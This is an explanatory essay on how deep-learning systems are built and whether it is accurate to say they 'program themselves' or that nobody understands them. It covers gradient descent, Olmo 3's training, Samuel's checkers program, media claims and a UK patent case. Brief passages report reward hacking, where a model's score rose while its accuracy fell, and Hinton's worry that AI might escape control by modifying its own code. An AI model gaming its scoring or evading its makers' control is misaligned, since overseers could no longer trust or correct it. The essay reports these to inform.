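# Whether Engineers Understand How Deep-Learning Systems Reach Their Outputs, and the Claim That Machines "Program Themselves"

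## What engineers write and what training produces

Deep learning is a method of making software in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the software's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights determine the behaviour of a neural network, a mathematical function that combines many simple units. Chatbots, speech transcribers, image recognisers and most other products now called AI contain neural networks. Since no person picks the weights, people often say that these systems "program themselves", and often add that not even the engineers know how the systems reach their answers. Judging these claims, the first about authorship and the second about understanding, requires some knowledge of what people write when they build such a system and what a calculation then fills in.

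### What people specify

Building a network begins with four decisions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes them as the components of any deep-learning system.

Engineers write the network's architecture as ordinary code before training starts. The architecture fixes how many units the network has, how they connect, and what arithmetic each one performs. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

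The data are examples, each usually pairing an input with a desired output. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on those examples. The learning rule is the procedure for changing the weights to reduce the loss. Almost every modern system uses some version of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

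Engineers choose how many weights the network has and draw their starting values at random, commonly from a bell curve centred on zero. They do not write the values that the finished network uses.

### One step of gradient descent

The smallest possible network has one weight and computes y = wx. Suppose the weight starts at w = 0.5, and the only training example has input x = 2 and target output 3. The network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 2. If the engineer chose squared error as the loss, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.

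The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. For this network, calculus gives it as 2 × (output − target) × x, which is 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the weight after multiplying it by a small number called the learning rate, which the engineer also chooses. With a learning rate of 0.1:

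new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The network now outputs 2.6, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 0.16. A second step takes the weight to 1.46 and the loss to 0.0064. Further steps bring the weight closer to 1.5, the value that fits the example exactly.

Somebody chose the example, the target, the squared loss and the learning rate, and those choices determine where the weight ends up, even though nobody typed 1.5 into the program. Some choices keep the weight from reaching a useful value. At a learning rate of 0.3, the first step overshoots to 2.9, the loss rises to 7.84, and it keeps rising with every later step.

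### From one weight to billions

The rule in the worked example also applies to large networks. The gradient becomes a list with one entry for each weight, and software computes the list in a single backward pass through the layers, a technique called backpropagation. The software then shifts all the weights a little at once. Practical versions add refinements, such as running averages of past gradients, but keep the same principle.

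Engineers also keep the same access to the numbers. They can record every weight, gradient, loss value and activation (the number a unit puts out for a particular input). Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity and not opacity, by which they mean concealment. They are right in that sense, but a person who can see every number may still be unable to follow what the numbers do together. Simon and colleagues argue for optimism, but they concede that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

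Adding weights changes the link between a weight and a meaning. In y = wx, the weight is the ratio of output to input. If the network instead computes y = w₁ × w₂ × x, any two weights whose product is 1.5 fit the example above, such as 1 and 1.5, 3 and 0.5, or −1 and −1.5. The random starting values determine which pair training arrives at, and neither weight has a meaning apart from the other. In a large network, billions of weights depend on one another in the same way, and the simple fixed functions between layers make each weight's effect vary with the input.

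*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that published the models' training data, code and intermediate versions along with the final weights. Commercial laboratories rarely disclose so much. The larger model, which is small by the standards of 2026, has about 32 billion weights in 64 layers, and a list of 5,120 numbers passes from layer to layer for each piece of text. The main phase of training covered 5.5 trillion pieces of text. Each update used the average loss over roughly 8 million of them, so the learning rule adjusted the weights about 650,000 times.

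### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a network that engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. The stages of training often overlap in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the token that actually follows. In the usual formula, a probability of 0.1 for the right token gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. No one has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the text. In practice, the software pools the predictions, millions at a time in the case of Olmo 3, and nudges the weights once per pool. Quanta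 Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* instead describes an algorithm that nudges the weights after each of trillions of predictions.

The human decisions at this stage are mostly about text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers and data workers collect, clean and standardise the material, filter out harmful content and duplicates, and adjust how much of it comes from each topic and source. They decide, for example, how much computer code to include, and a model trained on ten times as much code as another will behave differently.

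Pretraining produces a network that continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns it into one that answers. The loss and the learning rule can stay the same, but people now choose a set of demonstrations that pair instructions with good responses. They don't have to write the responses themselves. Ettinger and colleagues included synthetic examples, generated by other models, in which a chain of thought (working written out in words) comes before the answer.

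In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts instead of learning from demonstrations. A judge scores the attempts, and the learning rule changes the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be a second network. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, annotators compare answers and mark the better one, and developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a "reward model" that predicts what people would prefer. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

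For some tasks, an ordinary program can score the model's output, for example by running a unit test on code the model wrote or by checking a mathematical answer against the known one. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few processors, deals almost entirely with such tasks. In the simplest form of one common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt is scored 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure and compared with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The update makes the two passing attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the six failures less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the attempts produce no change in the weights. Verma recommends fine-tuning on demonstrations first, and then giving partial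 credit if the scores are still stuck at zero.

The judge reflects a human decision about what counts as good, and training raises the score as written, even where that differs from what its writer intended. In one of Verma's runs, the score rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. This is one practitioner's report about small models, but training rewards a model of any size for exploiting a loophole in the scoring program.

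Accounts differ on how closely people steer training. Quanta Magazine compares researchers to gardeners who water a tomato plant and have little more to do with its growth once training is under way. Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, uses the comparison there to make a different point, that a person can grow a tomato plant without knowing how it works. His point holds, but the suggestion that researchers have little to do during training fits less well with the record that Ettinger and colleagues kept of their larger reasoning model. That model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and would have cost about $2.75 million at market rates.

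| Stage of Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | What the team chose | Amount and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers and code; removal of duplicates; extra repetition of higher-quality text | 5.5 trillion tokens, about 45 days |
| Midtraining | Text rich in mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, then a merger of the resulting weights; about 1.5 days |
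| Long-context extension | Long documents, many of them scientific papers, mixed with earlier material | 100 billion tokens, about a day |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Example answers with chains of thought; four candidate learning rates | About two days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers; another search over learning rates | About 18 hours for one search, several days in practice |
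| Reinforcement learning | Problems in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, with ways to score them | About five days, then 21 more for a later version |

The team stepped in at each of the six stages to choose new material, but many of its decisions rested on experiment. Ettinger and colleagues explain that theory is less developed for the later stages, especially reinforcement learning, so they had to try several settings and keep the best. Even in pretraining, the larger model used a higher learning rate than the smaller one, a choice the paper calls unintuitive. The engineers therefore made many choices without being able to derive in advance what each would do to the weights.

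A language model by itself only turns text into probabilities for the next token. After training, engineers add a scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather. The scaffold places the question after a standing set of instructions and runs the model. If the output contains a request for a web search in an agreed format, the scaffold carries out the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. Developers choose the instructions, the tools, the permissions for each tool, and the point at which the system must stop or ask a person. In most products the weights stay fixed during this process, so a chatbot's behavior may change from one day to the next because someone edited an instruction, without any new training.

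### The contrast with Deep Blue

In a conventional program, people write the steps themselves. A common example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* claims that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, including those it generated while running. The article is a work of advocacy, an online companion to a book that argues against building superhuman AI, and it cites no document from the Deep Blue team. Still, the claim is plausible given the way such chess machines rate a position.

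The rating is a weighted sum. A programmer writes code that detects features of a position, such as an extra pawn or a rook on an open file, and the machine multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. If an extra pawn counts for 1.0 and the open file for 0.3, a position with both scores 1.3. The 0.3 is the value of the open file, and that explains it completely. Raising it to 0.6 makes the machine give up more to obtain open files.

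Some of those numbers may have been calculated rather than picked by hand. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a note by a member of the team behind Deep Blue's predecessor, describes software from the spring of 1988 that set the numbers by least-squares fitting. This method finds the values that minimize the total squared error, which is also the aim in the one-weight network above. The author was writing from memory twelve years after last touching the program, and the note concerns Deep Thought, so it does not establish how many of Deep Blue's numbers were set this way. It does show that setting numbers by calculation is neither new nor unique to neural networks.

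Deep Thought's weights differ from a deep network's in what they multiply. Deep Thought's builders defined the features first and then fitted the weights, so they knew which feature each weight applied to before it had a value. In a deep network, training produces the features as well. A weight in the thirtieth layer of Olmo 3 multiplies a quantity that the twenty-nine layers below it computed, and no person decided what that quantity should represent. Researchers can print it out for any input, but as Quanta Magazine points out, having all these numbers does not amount to an explanation and is little help in predicting how a model will respond to a new prompt.

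People can write a whole program and understand its parts without being able to predict its behaviour. Deep Blue's builders knew what each number in it meant, but the machine compared millions of positions a second, and they could not have named its next move without running it.

The later version of Olmo 3 solves 78 per cent of the problems in a 2025 American mathematics competition. Its architecture contains no method for solving them, so whatever method it uses lies in the weights. Gradient descent produced those weights from text that millions of people wrote, problems that a team selected and scores that the team defined. This raises the questions of who wrote the behaviour and whether anyone understands it, even though all the weights are open to inspection.

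## How the claim that machines program themselves arose

The idea that a computer might take over part of its programmer's work is almost as old as commercial computing. Early researchers meant this in a fairly exact sense, that a person would write a procedure for adjusting numbers and the machine would carry it out. Journalists, authors and executives later turned this into the claim that machines program or teach themselves, and from about 2016 they often added that nobody understands the result.

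### Arthur Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel described a program he had written at IBM. He reported that a computer "can be programmed so that it will learn" to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote the program.

Many writers credit Samuel with defining machine learning in this paper as the field that gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". The notes to an online copy at Fermat's Library, for example, attribute the definition to him and date it to 1959. The phrase does not occur in the paper, and Brennek also calls it a paraphrase in *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a biography on a personal website. The closest sentence is in the introduction, where Samuel complains that programmers have to spell out their methods in minute detail and predicts that programming computers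 to learn from experience "should eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". He expected programmers to have less work, but they would still program the computers to learn.

Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of terms, as in the chess machine Deep Thought three decades later. Each term measured something about the position, such as how many squares a side could move to. Samuel supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 at a time.

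In one of the two learning procedures, the program adjusted the weights as it played. After each move it compared its earlier score for the position with a new score that came from looking further ahead. If the earlier score was too low, terms that had favoured the position tended to gain weight, and those that had counted against it tended to lose weight. A term that repeatedly proved the least useful went to the back of a reserve list, and the next term on the list replaced it. Samuel called this version Alpha and ran it against Beta, a version whose weights stayed fixed during a game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After 28 games the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player.

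Samuel did not let the program change the weight for having more pieces than the opponent. If the sign of that weight had been reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces. He therefore regarded this term as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

Samuel could also read the learned weights. After 42 games he printed the largest ones next to the names of their terms, and the second-largest belonged to a term that counted kings in the centre of the board. As with Deep Thought, a person had defined the term before the program set its weight. Samuel wanted the program to generate its own terms, but wrote that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to make it do so. Training a deep network now produces such terms.

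Samuel rejected grander interpretations of his work. In 1960 he published a reply in *Science* to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned that machines might escape their makers' control. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (Strick, 2021) quotes a 1962 essay in which he described a mechanism for testing and altering weights automatically and concluded that "a machine so programmed" would learn from its experience. Samuel put "learn" in quotation marks.

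In his reply to Wiener, Samuel also made the stronger claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. This is hard to reconcile with his own finding that a program could outplay its author. Samuel had put in the rules, the terms and the learning procedure, but not the weights.

IBM and the press were less restrained. According to Brennek, IBM billed a Connecticut player as a master when the program beat him in 1962, and there was no publicity when the program lost all eight games against two world-class players in 1966. The press had already published much bolder claims about neural networks. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early network with adjustable connections, simulated on an IBM 704, the model of computer that Samuel used. The simulation learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts. The *New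 York Times* reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Samuel, who cited Rosenblatt's work, thought that neural networks should one day lead to general-purpose learning machines but that practical devices were a long way off.

### From "the end of code" to Knight's sentence

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, presented the idea to general readers in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). In ordinary computing, data go into an algorithm and a result comes out. In machine learning, the data and the desired result go in, and an algorithm that turns one into the other comes out. He concluded that computers write their own programs so that people don't have to. Domingos offered this as a plain description of machine learning, in which someone still supplies the data and decides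 what result to ask for.

In June 2016, *Wired* ran a cover story on the subject, "The End of Code", by its editor-at-large Jason Tanz. The story also ran under the headline "Soon We Won't Program Computers. We'll Train Them Like Dogs". The World's *The advancement of A.I. has the potential to fundamentally change* reports a radio interview with Tanz about the story. It grew out of a conversation with Andy Rubin, a founder of Android, who loved writing instructions and regretted that a programmer could not open up a trained system to see how it worked. Tanz did not expect coding to disappear any time soon, but he expected people to have "a much more abstracted kind of control" over computers. The producers nevertheless titled the interview *What Happens When The Machines Don't Need Us Anymore* (WNYC, 2016), above a summary that described a programmer training the machine by feeding it data.

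David Andersen, a computer scientist then on sabbatical at Google, answered the *Wired* story on his blog, da-data, in a post titled *Don't quit that programming career yet because of AI*. His example was the self-driving car, which has a laser scanner, a radar, speed sensors, cameras and backup systems, each running code that somebody wrote. The car also depends on maps that engineers compile from satellites, aircraft and camera cars. Andersen guessed that four cameras on a car that drives two hours a day would produce about 420 gigabytes of video, which someone has to store and manage before any network can learn from it. He added that people who use machine learning in practice are likely to spend more time cleaning and handling data than on the learning itself.

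Andersen concluded that machine learning increases the demand for programming because it lets people automate things they could not automate before. This is a good reply to a headline about the end of code, but it does not address the part of the system that nobody wrote by hand. A network's weights could still be the machine's work even if they were surrounded by millions of lines of human code. AI systems have also begun to write some of that surrounding code, which is self-programming in a more literal sense than adjusting weights.

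Will Knight brought the two claims together in "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", a 2017 article for *MIT Technology Review*. He wrote that the computers behind certain services "have programmed themselves, and they have done it in ways we cannot understand". Big Think's *Even AI Creators Don't Understand How Complex AI Works* quotes this sentence and the next, in which Knight adds that even the engineers who build the apps "cannot fully explain their behavior". The second sentence is more careful, because an engineer who cannot fully explain a system may still be able to explain much of it. The first leaves no room for partial knowledge and does not specify who "we" are.

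Knight's wording also suggests that people don't understand these systems because the systems program themselves, but either can occur without the other. Gradient descent can find the single weight in a network that computes y = wx, and anyone who can multiply will understand the result. Samuel's program adjusted 16 weights that he could read off a list. Conversely, people can write every line of a system and still lose track of how it works.

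In *Deep Learning is Eating Software*, Pete Warden argued that the change was no reason to worry because no one person can claim to understand what many large conventional systems are doing anyway. If Warden is right, Knight was too sweeping when he wrote that "we've never before built machines that operate in ways their creators don't understand", a sentence quoted in Afflictor's *The Mysterious Mind Of This Vehicle Points To A Looming Issue*.

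Warden, who worked at Google's parent company, Alphabet, was expanding on a phrase he had heard from Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. The phrase, "Software 2.0", is the title of Karpathy's 2017 essay and refers to software made of trained weights instead of written instructions. Warden saw teams at Alphabet replacing hand-written data processing with deep learning in many projects. He described developers becoming teachers, curators of training data and analysts of results, and he expected ordinary users to help build software by supplying examples of what they wanted. On this account, the work of telling the computer what to do passes from one group of people to another, with very little passing to the machine. Warden predicted that within ten years most software jobs would not involve programming. One reader replied that most code belongs to small, specific projects where nobody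 can act as a teacher, and another had no large set of examples for the problem at hand.

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor who ran an AI start-up, combined the two claims again in "The End of Programming", an essay in the January 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. He expected AI systems that run on trained weights to replace most software, and AI to write ordinary code for whatever simple programs people still needed. He also wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work".

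Robin Hill, a lecturer at the University of Wyoming, disputed that last sentence in Communications of the ACM later the same year, asking what it would mean to understand such a model. A network that recognises dogs puzzles people because they cannot find the parts of it that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur. Hill saw no reason to expect such parts. She argued that people may themselves recognise dogs by something they never mention, such as the gait or the tilt of the head, and noted that earlier societies explained personality with blood, bile and phlegm. She concluded that deep learning is a "white box", whose operations are completely known but whose results do not fit human concepts.

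Hill and Welsh disagree less than they appear to. Both accept that people can inspect the numbers but that inspection does not yield an explanation in familiar terms. Welsh calls this a lack of understanding, while Hill thinks people are asking for the wrong kind of understanding. Whether researchers can find meaningful features inside networks is partly an experimental question, and Hill's essay includes no experiments on it.

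### Two 60 Minutes broadcasts

In April 2023 the CBS television programme *60 Minutes* brought the claim to a mass audience. The correspondent Scott Pelley began by telling viewers that a machine had "taught itself how to speak to humans like a peer" (CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, 2023). He then visited Google, where he described its chatbot, Bard, as mostly self-taught.

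The most controversial passage concerned Bengali. "Some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have," Pelley said. His example was a Google program that had "adapted, on its own" when prompted in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting the program could now "translate all of Bengali". A CBS spokesperson later told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, the language model that Bard ran on.

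Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face and former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News gave its share as 0.026 per cent, while Fox News reported a figure of 0.006 per cent from Mitchell. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so if the percentages count tokens, they correspond to about 200 million and 47 million tokens of Bengali. Either amount is far more than anyone would need to pick up the basic patterns of a language. Mitchell said that a model prompted in Bengali draws on what it has already learned of Bengali, and that no AI can produce well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to.

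Google then defended a narrower claim. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate between them or answer questions, and that the model had learned those skills "on its own". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had similarly said on stage the year before that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English.

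The narrower claim is much more plausible, and it is interesting if true. A network that learns to predict text in two languages may learn to translate between them without being trained to translate. But text from the web can include a sentence next to its translation by accident, so testing the claim requires a thorough search of the data. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes* (Bjarnason, 2023) relays her further argument that a system's performance will naturally seem surprising if its makers keep people ignorant of the training data.

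Despite these corrections, the clip spread on social media again in February 2026, during a public argument about whether AI systems might be sentient. NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities"* (2026) reported the clip's return, but also told readers that Google had trained the model beforehand on a large multilingual dataset.

Pichai made the second claim in the same broadcast. He told Pelley that people in the field speak of a "black box" because "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong". He added that they had some ideas and their understanding was improving. His statement is about explaining particular answers, and it would be just as true of a model that had learned nothing unexpected. CBS placed it directly after the Bengali story, so viewers heard it as a comment on a machine that had apparently learned a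 language without being taught it.

Other parts of the transcript show how much human work the phrase "taught itself" can leave out. Pelley told viewers that humans did not program DeepMind's football-playing robots to play, but he also reported that engineers had used motion capture, recordings of human movement, to teach the program how to move, and had given the robots the aim of scoring. When *60 Minutes* used the robots again in its programme on Geoffrey Hinton, first broadcast in October 2023, it left out the motion capture and said that the robots "were told to score" and had to learn how on their own.

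Hinton, whose research helped make deep learning practical, gave the most precise version of the claim on either programme. CBS News later published the transcript of an updated edition as *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). Pelley objected that people must know how the technology works because it was designed by people. "No, it wasn't," Hinton replied. "What we did was we designed the learning algorithm." He compared this to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm interacts with data, he said, it produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, "but we don't really understand exactly how they ...". He had just said that researchers have a very good idea of roughly what the systems are doing.

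Hinton thus separates the procedure, which people wrote, from the network it produces. His comparison with evolution understates people's role in training. Nobody selects the environment in which wild animals evolve, but the team behind Olmo 3 chose the training material and the scoring. Animal breeding would be a closer comparison, since a breeder chooses which animals reproduce without designing their organs or necessarily knowing how the organs work.

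Pelley next asked about systems "autonomously writing their own computer code and executing their own computer code". Hinton called this a serious worry and said that systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. A finished system would then be altering itself, perhaps against its makers' wishes, whereas in training, a program that people wrote and started changes the weights. A viewer who had just heard that "the machine teaches itself" could easily have confused the two processes.

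Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, published an annotated transcript of the interview in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He thought that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake. He wrote that the interview was not what it should have been, but credited Hinton with bravery for speaking out.

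### Why the claim spreads

Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, who study the social effects of technology, described the pattern in 2020 and called it "enchanted determinism". The term refers to talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond current scientific knowledge, but also as deterministic, because the systems supposedly detect real patterns and use them to make accurate predictions. People usually have less reason to trust a prediction they cannot explain, but Campolo and Crawford argued that combining these two ideas gives the makers of AI power without responsibility. People have a reason to use a system they believe is accurate, and a reason not to expect anyone to account for it if they also believe it is beyond explanation.

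In the first *60 Minutes* programme, Pelley said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had "dreamed up" a chess strategy that no human had ever seen. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explained that the program plays against itself tens of millions of times and so explores parts of chess that people may not have considered. Both descriptions convey that the strategy was new, but only Hassabis's indicates how the program found it. The Big Think writer went further than Pelley and compared self-teaching machines to the gods that people create in their own image.

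An analysis of this kind shows how people talk but does not measure how the talk affects customers or regulators. Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation, and that the public should not allow companies to "displace that accountability to the so-called AI systems themselves". The Bengali case illustrates her point. If Google trained the model on Bengali text, one can ask where the text came from, who checked it, and what else was in the collection, but there is little to ask Google about if the model taught itself the language.

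Pelley did press Pichai on responsibility, asking why Google had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai answered that nobody fully understands the human mind either. That comparison doesn't explain the release, which Google's managers chose and could give reasons for. Pichai gave some elsewhere in the interview, saying that Google was holding back more advanced versions for further testing and using the first release to gather feedback.

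Part of the confusion arises because people do not specify who lacks the understanding. Joshua Cooper Ramo, an author who appeared on the same radio programme as Tanz, said that the people who control Google's and Facebook's algorithms may hold more power than any group in history, and that most people cannot understand how those algorithms work. Some of that ignorance is limited to outsiders, and a company could reduce it by publishing its data and methods. Engineers share the ignorance that Hinton described, and publication would not remove it. A company that calls its product a black box can make information it has not published look like something its own engineers do not understand.

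Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Mitchell wrote that keeping up a belief in "magic" properties "serves Google's PR goals". The Spanish technology site Xataka considered the same charge against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in an April 2025 essay that even his own team did not fully understand how its models work. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and a firm that claims to be bringing AI under control seems more valuable when AI seems more mysterious and powerful.

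Although companies may profit from the admission, Xataka concluded that it is probably true because people with different interests agree on it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and has no product to sell. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on how networks work internally, has published technical evidence for years about what researchers can and cannot identify inside them. These people are less independent than Xataka suggests, since Olah and Amodei work for the same company. But academics say much the same, as Martin Wattenberg of Harvard did in his tomato plant comparison.

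Xataka weakens its case by giving "emergent capabilities" as the technical name for the idea these people agree on. An emergent capability is a skill that appears in a larger model but not in smaller ones. Researchers could later explain a skill they had failed to predict, or they could expect a skill, such as translation, without knowing how the network performs it. Hinton's remarks and Olah's research concern how trained networks work. They support Knight's claim that engineers cannot fully explain what they have built, but not the story of a machine that learned Bengali without any Bengali to learn from.

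## Whether a trained network is a program the machine wrote

People who say that a machine programmed itself rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with three premises:

1. No person wrote the instructions that fix the system's output.
2. The weights, run on the architecture, are a program.
3. The machine produced the weights.

It seems to follow that the machine programmed itself.

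British courts spent several years on much of this argument because a patent depended on it. The company Emotional Perception AI had designed a neural network to recommend music and other media that would stir feelings similar to those from a file the user already liked. UK patent law excludes computer programs "as such", so the company did not want its network to count as a program. Its lawyer argued that nobody had given the computer a set of instructions, because the network "had trained itself". The company therefore used the first and third premises to deny the second.

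Sir Anthony Mann accepted this in the High Court in *Emotional Perception v Comptroller-General* in 2023, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2024. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a neural network is a program. It still allowed the company's appeal, because the claimed system also needed physical hardware and so was not a program "as such", according to the court's summary of *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). These rulings settle the meaning of "program" only in patent law, but the judges had to consider questions that arise for any trained network.

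### What people wrote

The first premise is true of the weights but not of everything that determines the output, because people write the architecture and, in a chatbot, the scaffold's standing instructions.

People also control what the weights become. The patent office's hearing officer, whose decision Mann quotes, objected that "the programmer defines the problem and the training approach" and that the network builds a model within those limits. For each pair of files, Emotional Perception's training software compared how far apart the network placed them with how far apart they were in meaning, and adjusted the weights until the two distances roughly agreed. The inventors had thought of comparing pairs and chosen the distances as the objective, and the hearing officer regarded those decisions as programming.

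Chatbot makers also write down how they want a model to behave, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. People or other models use such a document to write or score examples, and training then makes outputs that follow the document more likely. A guideline to admit uncertainty is a human instruction that affects the output, but the network does not execute it like a line of code. The trained model may admit uncertainty only in situations that resemble the examples.

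If a team repeats a training run with the same code, data, random starting values and order of arithmetic, it gets the same weights. The team's choices and the text it collected therefore determine the weights completely, even though nobody on the team picked any of them or could have predicted them. The first premise is true if "wrote" means picking the weights, but it is no reason to think that anything other than the team's code and data determined them.

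### Whether weights are a program

A file of weights looks more like a table of numbers than a list of steps. Emotional Perception argued that a program consists of "if-then" statements, defined by a human programmer, that set out exactly what the computer does. The Court of Appeal used a broader definition in its judgment (published by The National Archives). It described a computer as a machine that processes information, and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. The court explained that weights met this definition because changing them changes how the machine processes information (quoted by the patent attorneys Boult Wade Tennant).

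The Supreme Court treated the whole network as the program, according to the headnotes in IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026). On this view, the program includes the arrangement of the units and their connections as well as the weights. This is the better account, because weights do nothing without an architecture that determines what each one multiplies. It also weakens the claim that the machine wrote the program, since people wrote the architecture and the machine produced only the rest.

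Both definitions are broad enough to include y = 1.5x, which instructs a computer to multiply by 1.5. They do not settle whether a network's weights can contain the multi-step procedure people usually expect of a program.

In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) showed that a program written by a person can be converted into a neural network's weights without any training. Their compiler, also called Tracr, translates short programs written in a language called RASP into weights for a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

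One of these programs reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first step marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it is not. The second step averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the first step into weights for a layer that handles each position separately, and the second into weights for an attention layer, which moves information between positions. For each letter, a list of 14 numbers passes from layer to layer. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so the programmer knows what every number is for.

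Lindner and colleagues then used gradient descent to compress the lists into fewer numbers. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 numbers as it had with 14. In a version with 8 numbers, the compression removed the entries for the letters a, b and c, which are unnecessary for the task.

A second network, which sorts numbers, changed in a less expected way. The original used a separate slot for each position a number could take in the sorted order. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store the position as a single number. Gradient descent altered part of the method even though the training penalised both wrong answers and departures from the original network's values at every layer.

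Tracr's networks thus contain programs in the ordinary sense, and training can alter such a program in ways its programmers did not intend. This does not show how much of a language model's computation divides into readable steps. Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model with Tracr.

### The kernel-machine result

Pedro Domingos, who had told general readers that computers write their own programs, later proved a theorem that suggests a less program-like picture. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compares trained networks with an older method that makes predictions from stored examples. A kernel machine measures how similar a new input is to each training example, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient, and adds up the results:

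prediction = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here x is the new input, x₁ and x₂ are training inputs, K is the measure of similarity (the kernel), and the a's and b are numbers set by training.

Domingos counts two inputs as similar if a small change in the weights would move the network's outputs for both in the same direction. Each update to the weights is a sum of contributions, one from each training example. Each contribution shifts the output for any new input by an amount that depends on the error on the example and on how similar the example is to the new input. His proof adds the shifts from all the updates to the untrained network's output, which gives the trained network's output.

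In the one-weight network y = wx, the similarity of two inputs is their product. Training on the example x = 2 with target 3 raised the weight from 0.5 to 1.5. For a new input of 3, the untrained network outputs 1.5. The similarity between 3 and 2 is 6, and the errors over training add up to a coefficient of 0.5, so the example contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3. The total is 4.5, which matches the trained network's output of 1.5 × 3.

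Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, with all the examples stored on top of one another. He also doubted the common view that deep learning discovers new features, arguing that gradient descent only selects from features the architecture already defines. If so, a trained network is more like a way of looking up old examples than a new program.

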